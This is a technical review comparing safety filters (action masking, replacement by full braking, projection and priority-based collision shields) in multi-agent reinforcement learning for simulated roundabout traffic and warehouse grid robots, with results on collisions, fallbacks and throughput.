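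The more reliable approach is recursive feasibility, which rules out such dead ends in advance. The original 12-metre check has this property. Under full braking, the available distance and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so the car keeps any spare room it has.

Xu and colleagues extend this reasoning to many cars on curved roads. They check that every car could still brake to a standstill. If the predicted braking paths stay clear of one another and of the lane edges, braking remains available at the next step. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) use another version for a drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Their filter plans a short sequence of actions that must end in a region where a known controller can keep the drone safe.

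These guarantees hold for the model used in the calculation, which for Xu and colleagues assumes that cars move as predicted, cooperate, and exchange their positions and routes without delay. The guarantee also relies on full braking always remaining available, so it ensures that the car has enough room for a full stop but does not prevent full stops.

Their work also allows a comparison between replacement and projection. Model predictive shielding, a replacement method, can use the same prediction and the same braking manoeuvre to decide whether an action is safe, so the two differ only in how they respond to an unsafe one. For the car 12 metres from the line, replacement gives an acceleration of −6 m/s², while projection gives −1.44 m/s².

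### Why several agents stop together

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of how separate safeguards can stop a whole team. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is both choosing 1. At a merge point, 0 could mean yielding and 1 going.

When two cars can each go or yield, three of the four combinations are safe, and a central controller could allow all three. But each car might instead have its own mask, which permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other car does. Going is unsafe if the other car goes too, so both masks forbid it. Both cars must then yield, although either could safely go if the other yielded.

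The loss grows with the size of the group. If ten cars approach a point that only one can use at a time, there are eleven safe combinations. In ten of them a single car goes while the rest wait, and in the other all ten wait. Masks based on the worst case allow only the combination in which all ten wait. More finely spaced acceleration options do not solve this, because the masks are computed without information about what the other cars will do.

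Adalat and colleagues restore the missing options with contracts. If a contract binds one agent to choose 0, the other can safely choose 1. Their method checks all agents' promises together before the contracts are used, so each agent can rely on the others' promises without circular reasoning. During training, a selection algorithm learns which approved contract gives the team the highest reward. Each agent still uses only its own mask when it acts.

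Projection filters have the same problem in a different form. In Xu and colleagues' decentralised filter, two cars share a limited allowance for deviating from their planned braking paths. The car approaching the other gets the larger share, because an equal split would waste half the allowance on a car that is moving away and cannot use it.

The shares must add up to the whole, and then neither car needs information about what the other has decided. However, the filter rejects safe combinations in which one car uses more than its share and the other uses less. A projection filter can therefore slow both cars when slowing one would have been enough.

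The fallback can also stop more cars than necessary. Xu and colleagues tested a central version of their filter that had more information but put both cars of a conflicting pair into maximum braking. It used the fallback 7.4 times per thousand agent-steps, compared with 3.3 when each car could switch only itself to the fallback.

Cars with identical policies and safeguards are likely to react in the same way. If two cars brake for each other, each may then find the merge point clear and accelerate, which recreates the conflict and makes both brake again. Something has to break the symmetry, such as a right of way, a contract or a difference in arrival time.

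A single agent can fall into a similar cycle, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a controller that repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit, while the filter repeatedly stops it. A car might accelerate towards a slower vehicle, brake when the safeguard triggers, and accelerate again as soon as a gap opens. This can happen with both masking and projection because the policy doesn't account for the filter. Small corrections make the braking and acceleration milder but do not by themselves end the cycle.

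### How overrides affect learning

Training raises the scores of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the scores of actions that turned out worse. For a softmax policy, the size of each change depends on the action's probability. A masked action has zero probability and the policy never takes it, so training doesn't directly change its score. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that these updates are still a valid way to improve a masked policy.

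Masking also means that the policy does not learn that the masked action is bad. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore punishes a permitted action with a poor result more than a forbidden one. The car's score for accelerating towards the line depends only on training in other situations, so the car may well accelerate if someone removes the mask after training.

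Projection, like replacement, hides the differences between unsafe proposals. For the car 12 metres from the line, proposed accelerations of −1, 0 and +3 all become −1.44 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When a filter controls both acceleration and steering, it removes only the differences perpendicular to the safe set's boundary, so proposals that differ along the boundary still lead to different actions.

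Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training through such a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner observes only its consequences, and the critic must learn from experience that many proposals lead to the same result. The second makes the filter the final layer of the policy and calculates how a small change in the proposal would alter the executed action. When the car proposes an unsafe action, a small change in the proposal does not alter the executed action, so the learning signal along that direction is exactly zero.

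Under mild assumptions, both approaches have the same best achievable result. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this approach matched or outperformed the other across a range of tasks.

The usual remedy is to penalize interventions, as Xu and colleagues do. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the square of the correction, which worked best among the penalties they tried. For the car, proposing +3 would incur a penalty of 19.7 units and holding speed a penalty of 2.1, although both lead to the same braking. The policy can therefore learn that holding speed was closer to safe, whereas a fixed penalty would discourage both proposals equally.

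Projection can map several unsafe proposals to the same executed action. The ray mask of Stolz and colleagues avoids this problem by mapping every proposal to a different action, but unlike projection, it also changes safe proposals.

Blending keeps proposals distinct too, until λ, the weight on the safe action, reaches 1. It multiplies the policy's exploration noise by 1 − λ, so the agent explores less as it approaches danger.

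Cao and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Their safe controller pulled the cart towards the centre of the track, while the learning policy had to reach a target at the centre or 0.1 or 0.2 metres from it. With abrupt replacement and an off-centre target, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors rose sharply, whereas with blending the weight on the safe controller continued to fall.

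The experiment supports their explanation that abrupt overrides can stall learning, at least when the fallback works against the task, as full braking does when a car's task is to make progress. But the test compared blending with replacement, so it provides little evidence about projection.

### Training with the safeguard or adding it later

Training without a mask does little to teach a policy which of the remaining actions is best once a mask intervenes. The car might rarely have chosen −6 or −2 at 12 metres from the line, so their relative scores would be close to arbitrary. Training with the mask gives the policy practice in these situations. It can also learn to slow down earlier if arriving with only one safe action left tends to reduce its reward.

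Training without a mask can also damage a policy in situations not seen in training. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses how repeatedly lowering the scores of invalid actions causes this. Because a neural network uses the same internal features for many situations, the reductions spread to situations where those actions are valid. A car that learns not to accelerate at blocked merges could then become less likely to accelerate at open ones. Adding a mask later would not help, because a mask removes unsafe actions but does not restore the scores of safe ones.

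For projection, the evidence also favours training with the filter on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared training with and without the filter on a small drone, in simulation and in flight. Training with the filter prevented violations during training, required less experience, improved tracking and reduced chattering. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains with the filter it will use later and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. Xu and colleagues found that further training with their filter reduced the use of maximum braking more than tenfold.

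Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a policy may come to depend on a filter it has always had and perform badly without it. They do not consider this dependence a problem if the filter stays on, and penalizing corrections reduces it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger theoretical argument for training with the safeguard. It proves that a suitable filter does not lower the best reward a policy can eventually achieve. The filter must always output a safe action and never change an action that is already safe. Here, an action is "safe" if the agent can still avoid failure forever afterwards.

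The filter turns any policy's behaviour into that of some safe policy, so the filtered agent cannot do better than the best safe policy. It can do equally well because the filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged.

This argument does not require the substituted action to be close to the original. A filter that replaces every unsafe action with full braking can meet both conditions, and a policy trained with it could in principle learn never to trigger it. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot car trained with a filter that switched to a fallback controller had no violations, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. So if hard overrides cause lasting losses, the cause must be something the theorem leaves out.

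There are several possible explanations. A coarse set of actions may not contain the best safe one, and an overly cautious check rejects actions that are safe. The replacement safeguard in Cao and colleagues' cart experiment breaks the second condition because it switches on at a threshold in the cart's state, so it can override safe actions too. AutoSafe also breaks this condition because it starts blending before the boundary. Training may also stop long before the policy reaches its best possible performance, in which case a clearer learning signal could noticeably improve the results.

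The theorem also assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed, so it does not directly cover several agents that learn at once. It does not remove the worst-case problem at the merge point either. If each car's safeguard must allow for every move by the other car, its list of safe actions does not include proceeding, and training under that safeguard cannot add it.

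## Simulated roundabout and intersection traffic with only the safeguard changed

The calculations show how a safeguard can brake harder than necessary, but not how much efficiency traffic loses as a result. Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They ran ten crash-prone driving policies in simulated traffic and changed only the safeguard between sets of runs.

The simulation uses maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection without traffic lights, both in Aachen, Germany, with 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. Each car follows a random route at up to 50 km/h and starts again on a new route when it reaches its exit or crashes. The policies come from an early stage of training, when they still drove fast and collided often. Half of them were trained on each map. With each safeguard, every policy drove three one-minute runs on each map, for a total of 60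 runs, or one hour of simulated traffic.

All the safeguards took nominal actions from the same policies and used the same solver and the same fallback of maximum braking while steering along the middle of the route. The traffic could still differ, because once two safeguards respond differently to a conflict, the cars end up in different places and the policies propose different actions. The results therefore also reflect any later conflicts that a safeguard causes or avoids.

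### Looking ahead to a standstill

For each candidate action, the filter that Xu and colleagues propose predicts where the cars would go if they carried out their actions for one time step and then braked as hard as possible until they stopped. From 50 km/h, this prediction covers at most 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

At each predicted step, the filter treats the cars as rectangles and measures the gaps between them and between each car and the edges of its lane. It then subtracts a required clearance of 10 cm between cars and 2 cm at the lane edges. The backup value, B, is the smallest remaining gap along the whole braking path. If two cars are 30 metres apart now but their braking paths would end with only one metre more than the required clearance between them, B is one metre.

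The barrier condition is

B(next state) ≥ (1 − λ)·B(present state).

The decay rate λ, like γ in the example of the car 12 metres from the line, is the largest share of the margin that the cars may use up in one step. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever B is not negative, so the filter is recursively feasible.

### Replacement by full braking

The main alternative in the experiment is model predictive shielding, which Bastani (2019) described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. It carries out the learned action if a backup policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise uses the backup policy at once. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the states from which the backup policy can keep the system safe "recoverable". If the backup policy brings the agent to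 a halt, a state is recoverable only when the agent has enough distance left to stop.

With several agents, the safeguard also has to determine which ones brake. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) tested this with three or four simulated robots among obstacles. In the simplest version, all the robots brake as hard as possible when any one is in danger. The improved version brakes only the endangered robots and any others that their braking would endanger.

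Both versions of the safeguard prevented every collision in 500 episodes, but the robots reached their goals far more often with the improved version, in many cases about ten times as often. The policy and the braking manoeuvre were the same, so the difference comes from how many robots had to brake. With four robots, even the improved version led to far fewer robots reaching their goals than the unprotected policy did, probably because the robots got in one another's way more often.

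Xu and colleagues give model predictive shielding the same braking paths and margins as their own filter. With λ = 1, the two methods also check the same condition for the traffic as a whole. They differ in how they handle an action that fails the check.

### Twenty times as many fallbacks, nearly the same throughput

Neither safeguard had a collision in its 60 runs. The fallback rates differed by a factor of 20, but throughput differed by less than 2 percent.

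| Safeguard | Collisions per km | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| Replacement by full braking | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Projection with the braking-path check, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |
| Projection with the braking-path check, λ = 0.1 | 0 | Not reported | 1.02 |
| Projection with the same margins but a one-step check | 0.61 | – | 0.91 |

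Both safeguards raised throughput by more than a third, because cars that avoid crashing don't have to start again. The gap between the two safeguards is much smaller, about 70 cars out of 4,300 over the hour of simulated traffic. Xu and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison, and random variation between runs could plausibly produce a difference of that size.

Fallbacks are short, which helps explain the result. One thousand agent-steps are 100 seconds of driving by one car. In that time, shielding applied its fallback for a total of 6.6 seconds and projection for 0.3 seconds. If the fallback steps are spread out, each one slows the car by about 2 km/h, and the car regains that speed in 0.2 seconds at maximum acceleration. At 25 km/h, each dip delays the car by about 0.013 seconds, so 65.7 of them would delay it by less than a second.

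The same 65.7 steps could stop a car from 50 km/h almost three times if they were consecutive, but the fallback rate does not show how they were spaced. The rate also includes steps in which a car is already stationary, because the fallback for a stationary car is to stay where it is. A car that waits four seconds at the roundabout while its policy keeps selecting actions to enter could add 40 fallbacks without braking.

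The count also favours projection. Shielding can only respond with full braking, so all its interventions count as fallbacks, while projection's count includes only the steps at which the filter found no acceptable smaller correction. In a later test with the same policies, the projection filter changed 13.7 percent of all actions, or 137 per thousand. It therefore seems to have intervened about twice as often as shielding, but nearly always without using the fallback.

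One reason may be that the projection filter ran with λ = 0.5, so it intervened before the margin was gone. This setting does not explain the similar throughput, because Xu and colleagues also ran their filter with λ = 1 and saw no loss.

The study did not measure energy use, which could differ between the methods even though their throughput was nearly equal. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 25 km/h loses about 6 kJ of kinetic energy in one isolated step of full braking. At that speed, 65.7 such steps per 100 seconds of driving would remove about 390 kJ, as much as 2.7 full stops from 50 km/h, while 3.3 steps would remove 20 kJ. But if most of shielding's fallbacks happened while cars were waiting, the loss would be close to zero. Projection's many smaller corrections also use energy, and the study does not report their size.

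The study also does not report how many cars came to a full stop under each safeguard, which would show directly whether abrupt braking causes stops that a smaller correction avoids.

The experiment also didn't test masking, which is different from replacing an action. A coarse mask that leaves only full braking would act like shielding at that step, while a mask with finer options could let the car slow gently. But a mask that accounts for every possible move by the other cars could block actions that both safeguards in this experiment would accept. The shielding result is therefore neither a best case nor a worst case for masking.

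### Projection filters that still collided

Projection alone did not make the cars safe. Xu and colleagues tested five projection filters, four of which use barrier functions from earlier research. All five use a one-step condition, which does not check whether the cars can still stop. Cars collided under every filter, between 0.25 and 1.22 times per kilometre, mostly with the edges of the lane. The filters relaxed their conditions in 18 to 59 percent of time steps because no available action satisfied them.

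With the best of the five, 1.12 cars per second reached their exits, fewer than the 1.18 under abrupt braking. The worst, which uses a simplified measure of a car's position relative to the lane, had a rate of 0.75, lower than with no safeguard. It prevented few collisions while slowing the traffic.

The researchers changed one part of the filter at a time. With the exact shapes of the cars but a one-step condition, the filter still had 0.61 collisions per kilometre. When they kept the braking-path check but replaced each rectangle with a capsule, a slightly larger shape with rounded ends, there were no collisions and throughput stayed at 1.20. The only visible drawback was that fallbacks doubled to 6.9 per thousand agent-steps. In this traffic, the choice of safety condition therefore mattered much more than whether the response was abrupt or gentle.

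Traffic can be free of collisions even when a safety guarantee doesn't hold. A filter with a fixed prediction time and an equal split of responsibility between two cars also had no collisions, and its throughput was 1.19. But in 14 of its 60 runs, the traffic reached a state from which full braking would have violated a required clearance. The policies happened to avoid a crash each time.

### A projection filter that was too cautious

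With λ = 0.1, the cars may use only a tenth of their remaining margin in each step. This setting also prevented collisions, but it cut throughput from 1.20 to 1.02 cars per second, which is 14 percent lower than with abrupt braking.

For example, the car approaching a line at 10 m/s has 3.67 metres of spare stopping room when it is 12 metres away. Holding its speed for one 0.1-second step uses one metre of that room. With λ = 0.5, the car may use 1.83 metres in a step, so the filter does not intervene and would even allow it to accelerate at its limit of 3 m/s². With λ = 0.1, it may use only 0.37 metres, so it must already brake at about 3.8 m/s².

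A low decay rate therefore makes cars slow down for conflicts that are still some way off and may never happen. The filter still makes the smallest change that satisfies its condition, but that change is large. Xu and colleagues tried several values of λ and chose 0.5, which gave the highest throughput among the settings that were nearly as safe as the safest. They tuned the other filters in the same way. An engineer who sets λ for a new road without such tests could easily lose more traffic flow to caution than to abrupt braking.

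By comparison, the lack of coordination between the cars' filters reduced speeds only slightly. In a separate test with 2 to 50 vehicles on the roundabout, Xu and colleagues compared their filter, in which each car computes its own correction, with the central version. Average speeds were within 1 percent of each other with up to 20 vehicles, and beyond that traffic was at most 5 percent slower with the separate filters. From 20 vehicles on, the central version took longer than the 0.1 seconds available per step, while the separate filters averaged at most 8 milliseconds.

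This loss is much smaller than in the example of ten cars that all wait at a merge point, each allowing for the worst. It is smaller because these cars broadcast their positions and routes, and each filter can rely on the others to keep to their share of the margin.

### Training the policy to need fewer corrections

Xu and colleagues also trained the same ten policies further with a safeguard switched on and reduced the reward whenever it intervened. With a as the acceleration and ω as the steering rate that the car carried out, and a_nom and ω_nom as the policy's proposals, the reward r at each step becomes

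r − ζ·Δt·( |a − a_nom| / v_max + |ω − ω_nom| / δ_max ).

Here Δt is the time step of 0.1 seconds, v_max is the speed limit, δ_max is the largest steering angle, and the weight ζ is 3. If the policy's action is to hold speed, the penalty is 0.03 when projection changes it to braking at 1.44 m/s² and 0.13 when replacement changes it to full braking. Replacing an acceleration of 3 m/s² with full braking gives a penalty of 0.19.

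Each policy trained on its own map and on the other one, giving 20 training runs per safeguard. Xu and colleagues then removed the safeguard and measured how often the policies collided. Before the extra training, the rate in this test was 0.89 collisions per kilometre.

| Safeguard during the extra training | Collisions per km while training | Collisions per km afterwards, without a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
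| None | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| Best one-step projection filter | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Replacement by full braking | 0 | 0.04 |
| Projection with the braking-path check | 0 | 0.04 |

Replacement did as well as projection here, which is evidence against the general claim that abrupt overrides prevent a policy from learning. Cao and colleagues supported that claim with their cart experiment, but their replacement safeguard worked against the task when the target was off-centre. The penalty used here also gives the learner information that replacement would otherwise hide. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the training without the penalty, so they can't show how much of the result depends on it.

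After training with projection, the same filter changed 6.1 percent of the policy's actions instead of 13.7 percent. Fallbacks dropped from 3.1 to 0.23 per thousand agent-steps, or about one every seven minutes for each car. The policy's throughput without any filter also rose from 0.86 to 1.02 cars per second, so it did not become safer by standing still. The study gives no corresponding fallback rate for policies trained with replacement, so it is unclear whether those also learned to avoid hard braking.

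A barrier function can also shape the policy through the reward, without filtering actions. In the earlier stage of the study, Xu and colleagues used the backup value to set the reward from the start of training. During training, the resulting policies drove at 38 to 40 percent of the speed limit, compared with 47 to 51 percent under the other two rewards. But their throughput on the training map was almost the same, at 1.05 cars per second compared with 1.03 and 1.08 for the others.

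The choice of reward also affects how much a filter has to correct. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, trained policies for an intersection with three kinds of reward and calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected each policy, without applying the corrections. On their scale, the best policy from each kind of reward would have needed corrections of 1.3, 1.9 and 10.0 percent. The same filter could therefore seem much more disruptive with one policy than with another.

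### The same roundabout with human drivers

In the last stage, Xu and colleagues compared ten of the further-trained policies, running with the projection filter on, to human drivers whom a drone had recorded on the same roundabout. They selected 112 periods in which only cars and vans were present, covering 1,264 vehicles that drove 115 km in total. They then replaced every driver with a simulated one that entered at the same time and speed and followed the same route.

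| | Human drivers | Policies with projection filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk (root mean square) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

The simulated cars had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14 percent shorter. About 90 percent of the time saved came before they joined the ring. The human drivers usually let a car on the ring pass if it was due at the merge point within 3.9 seconds, whereas the policies were likely to enter unless it was due within 1.4 seconds.

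These numbers do not show what the safeguard contributed. The simulated cars have access to where all the others are and where they are going, which human drivers have to guess. They also don't follow the rule that traffic on the ring has right of way, because the filter allows any safe entry. Every car cooperates, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Xu and colleagues did not run the recorded traffic with replacement instead of projection, so shielding might have avoided just as many stops.

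It is also unclear whether the policies would have used less energy than the human drivers. The figures imply that about 150 fewer vehicles stopped before the ring. A 1,500 kg car that no longer has to stop from 10 m/s keeps 75 kJ of kinetic energy. But a car that enters early can force another to slow down. In one scenario in the study, the entering car avoids a 5.4-second wait, while the car on the ring brakes from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The second car loses 88 percent of its kinetic energy but isn't counted as a stop. Jerk was nearly four times as high, which suggests that the policies also change speed more abruptly, although jerk alone doesn't determine energy use. Neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk.

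### Other tests of safeguards in multi-agent driving

Few other studies of multi-agent driving come as close to changing only the safeguard. Two of them, both about cars merging onto a motorway, compare the same kind of learner with and without a safeguard, although each version was trained separately.

Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, used a supervisor that replaces a car's action when it predicts a conflict. It picks whichever available action leaves the largest safety margin, which can mean changing lanes, speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. It handles the cars one at a time, starting with those that have the least room.

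A supervisor that predicted eight steps, or 1.6 seconds, ahead reduced the collision rate in medium traffic from 0.07 to zero and raised the average speed from 20.3 to 24.1 m/s. In dense traffic, the collision rate fell from 0.16 to zero and the average speed rose from 21.7 to 22.7 m/s. When the supervisor predicted 12 steps ahead in dense traffic, the average speed fell to 21.3 m/s, lower than without a supervisor, and some collisions returned because long predictions of human drivers are unreliable. The automated cars could not choose to slow below 10 m/s, so the test provides little evidence about full stops.

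Hegde and Bouroche (2025), in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, applied projection to the cars' speed, making the smallest change that keeps each car at least half a second behind the one ahead. Their shield also cancels unsafe lane changes. The shielded cars never crashed. They averaged 28.4 m/s in light traffic, faster than the unshielded cars' 27.7 m/s, but 26.5 m/s in moderate traffic, slower than the unshielded cars' 27.3 m/s. Replacement raised speeds in one merging study and projection had mixed effects in the other, but the studies used different traffic and learners, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

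A better check can also make replacement less restrictive. The shield in Xu and colleagues' experiment accepts an action only if full braking along the route would be safe afterwards. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) instead samples many possible continuations, including ones that pass an obstacle on either side, and keeps the proposed action if at least one is safe. If none is, it uses the next action from a safe sequence it stored earlier, and that action need not be maximum braking.

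*Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (Song, 2026) includes actual masking in a simulated intersection with up to 10 cars and 15 delivery robots. The proposed safeguard uses a learned prediction of risk and shifts each action slightly to reduce that risk. For example, it might lower an acceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s². Song argues that cars with an action mask often stop completely when slowing down would be enough, and that this wastes significant energy. Song measured reward, collisions, success rate and delay, but not stops or energy.

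The masked and corrected agents also differ in more than how their safeguards respond to an unsafe action. The masked agents choose from a fixed set of actions and assume that other vehicles keep a constant speed, while the corrected agents can choose any acceleration within their limits and use a learned model to predict how traffic will develop. The masked agents ended training with a lower reward, which Song attributes to the mask's caution. But the coarser set of actions or the cruder prediction could also have lowered the reward, even if both groups had used the same kind of safeguard.

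## Warehouse-style grid robots: waiting versus taking the next-best move

Safeguards can be compared more fairly on simulated warehouse robots than on simulated cars. Researchers have run the same trained network on a grid, with the same five actions, under two safeguards: one makes colliding robots wait, and the other gives a blocked robot its next-best move. In one test with 100 robots, every robot reached its goal in 42 percent of runs with waiting and 97 percent with next-best moves.

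### Five actions and two rules

The task is called multi-agent path finding. The floor is a grid of cells, some of them obstacles. At each time step, a robot moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell, and two adjacent robots may not swap cells, because they would have to pass through each other.

In the standard version, each robot has one goal and stays there after arriving. A run succeeds only if all the robots are at their goals before time runs out, so the run fails if even one robot out of 200 is stuck. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* that this version is harder than giving each robot a new goal on arrival, because parked robots get in the way. A robot's path cost is the number of steps until it reaches its goal and stays there, so each step it waits on the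 way adds one.

Central planners that use the whole map solve many of these tasks well. Learned policies are attractive because each robot can run its own copy and needs information only about nearby cells. Most of the policies in this section learned by imitating a central planner rather than by trial and error. Each policy outputs a probability for each of the five actions. Two robots can still choose the same cell, so a safeguard called a collision shield checks the moves before the robots make them.

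### How one wait forces others

The simplest collision shield replaces every colliding move with a wait, a form of action replacement in which the prepared action is a stop. Suppose robot A is just west of a junction and heading east, robot B is just north of it and heading south, and robot C is directly behind A. The policies select moves that would take A and B into the junction and C into the cell A is leaving.

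1. A and B would collide in the junction, so the shield makes both wait.
2. A now stays in its cell, so C would run into it. The shield makes C wait too.
3. Any robot following C has to wait for the same reason, and so on down the queue.

No robot has moved, so every policy receives the same observation at the next step. If each policy always picks its most probable action, the robots keep proposing the same moves and waiting indefinitely, so they are in deadlock.

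Choosing actions at random according to their probabilities can break the pattern. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decentralized Master-Mind* with two robots that must swap ends of a narrow corridor with one side cell where either can step aside. Three existing types of policy learned that one robot should go while the other waits, but not which one should go. Because the robots chose independently, both went or both waited in about half of the samples.

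If each robot goes with a probability of 50 percent, two robots that keep trying lose only one step on average. The delay grows when both are very likely to go. At a probability of 90 percent each, exactly one of them goes in only 18 percent of attempts, and the pair loses 4.6 steps on average.

Even frequent forced waits don't always lead to deadlock. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that lets neighbouring robots exchange messages before they move. In a simulated warehouse with 128 robots, the policy's moves would have caused an average of 227 collisions per run, which the simulator turned into waits. All the robots still reached their goals within 128 steps in every run. With 192 robots, there were 1,175 of these would-be collisions per run, or at least one for every 21 robot-steps, and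 94 percent of runs succeeded.

### Moving in order of priority

The alternative shield uses an algorithm called priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), which dates from 2019. Veerapaneni and colleagues feed it each policy's full set of probabilities instead of only the chosen action. The algorithm then assigns moves as follows:

1. It takes the robots in order of priority and goes through each robot's actions from most to least preferred. It skips cells that another robot has reserved, as well as swaps.
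2. If the preferred cell contains a robot that has no move yet, that robot inherits the higher priority and is next in line. It can't wait, because its cell is now reserved.
3. If that robot has nowhere to go, the algorithm backtracks and tries the first robot's next choice.

In the tests, robots far from their goals start with high priority. A robot's priority drops to zero when it reaches its goal, so it then has to make way for others.

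At the junction, suppose C has the highest priority, followed by B and then A. B's second choice is the cell to its west.

| Robot | Cell tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C | The cell A occupies | A has no move yet, so it inherits C's priority |
| A | The junction | Free, so A takes it and C can follow |
| B | The junction | Reserved for A |
| B | The cell to the west | Free, so B takes it |

All three robots move. If the junction and the cells beside A had been blocked, A would have had no move, and the algorithm would have tried C's second choice.

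The sidestep helps A and C, which keep moving instead of stopping because of B, but it doesn't save B any time. If B is heading for the cell just south of the junction, it arrives after four steps whether it goes around behind C or waits for A and C to cross.

The PIBT shield is a form of action masking in which each robot's mask depends on the moves the algorithm has already assigned. It therefore avoids the worst-case assumptions that can stop a whole team when each robot's mask is computed separately. Projection has no natural equivalent for discrete moves like these.

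PIBT needs an ordered list of actions, but a policy outputs probabilities. The list can be ranked strictly by probability, or sampled by repeatedly drawing from the remaining actions in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose B's policy gives 60 percent to the junction, 25 percent to the western cell and 15 percent to waiting. When the junction is taken, B always moves west under strict ranking. Under sampling, it moves west 62.5 percent of the time and waits 37.5 percent of the time, the same proportions as a softmax mask that removes the junction.

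### The same network under both shields

Veerapaneni and colleagues compared the shields on a 32 by 32 grid with obstacles in 10 percent of the cells. They used 25 sets of starts and goals and repeated each with five random seeds. They tested MAGAT, an existing network design in which nearby robots exchange messages, and a much smaller network without communication, which they trained themselves. Neither network received extra training for the PIBT shield.

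The table shows the share of successful runs. In the last column, PIBT runs without a learned policy and prefers the move that brings each robot closest to its goal. A dash means there is no result because the method had already failed completely with fewer robots.

| Robots | MAGAT, waiting | MAGAT, PIBT shield | Small network, waiting | Small network, PIBT shield | PIBT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
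| 50 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | – | 88% | 98% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | – | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | – | 0% | – | 0% | 55% |

Path lengths are comparable only with 50 robots, because MAGAT with waiting solved too few of the larger tasks. The PIBT shield shortened MAGAT's average path by 8 percent, from 25.6 steps with waiting to 23.5. The shield therefore mainly affected whether the robots finished at all.

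In recordings of the runs, when robots waited, mostly those at the edge of a crowd could move, and those inside took longer to get out. With the PIBT shield, whole groups moved together, and robots could get past others parked at their goals. The shield added only about 3 percent to MAGAT's running time with 200 robots.

Sampling the order of preferences worked better than ranking them strictly, and the gap widened quickly as the number of robots grew. Many of the failures with strict ranking were livelocks, in which two robots kept moving back and forth between the same few cells. Sampling made livelocks less common, apparently because the robots did not keep repeating the same choices.

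With 200 or more robots, PIBT alone did better than either network, so much of the improvement may come from the algorithm and not from the policy's second choices. Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) found support for this in a follow-up study, *Work Smarter Not Harder*. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and tested them under both shields on 27 maps, including cities, mazes and warehouses. With the waiting shield, the networks did poorly on most maps, even when trained on the largest dataset. With the PIBT shield, a network trained for four minutes on the smallest dataset succeeded about as often as one trained on roughly 100 times as much data.

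However, the network's results closely followed those of PIBT alone, and its paths were longer. Veerapaneni and colleagues suspect the network mostly learned to head straight for the goal. They recommend that future studies always include PIBT alone as a comparison.

In the most common remaining failure, a robot parked at its goal blocked another, which often jittered back and forth in front of it. Choosing a different next move doesn't solve this problem, because the parked robot should have let the other pass before entering its goal.

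### Newer policies benefit unequally

The PIBT shield still helps policies from 2026, but by very different amounts. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026) tested ten policies with and without the shield on the same 2,800 tasks. The shield raised the success rate of all ten, by 9 to 43 percentage points. The table shows four of the policies.

| Policy | Success without PIBT shield | Success with PIBT shield |
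|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT | 37.4% | 80.1% |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| MAGAT, smaller version | 62.4% | 78.4% |
| ReCAT, larger version | 85.6% | 94.9% |

HMAGAT, which models groups of neighbouring robots, performs far worse than the others without the shield, but with it matches MAPF-GPT-DDG and outperforms the smaller MAGAT. ReCAT, a new design by Suzuki and Okumura, gains the least from the shield, partly because it has less room to improve.

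This makes policies harder to compare, as Vyaltsev and colleagues warned in their May 2026 study of robots that exchange messages. They tested five policies with the PIBT shield, which often helped, but not always. A version of MAPF-GPT with 85 million parameters did worse with the shield in mazes with few robots, possibly because this policy uses its own past actions as input. When the shield overrides an action, the history no longer resembles the histories in the policy's training data, and its later choices may suffer.

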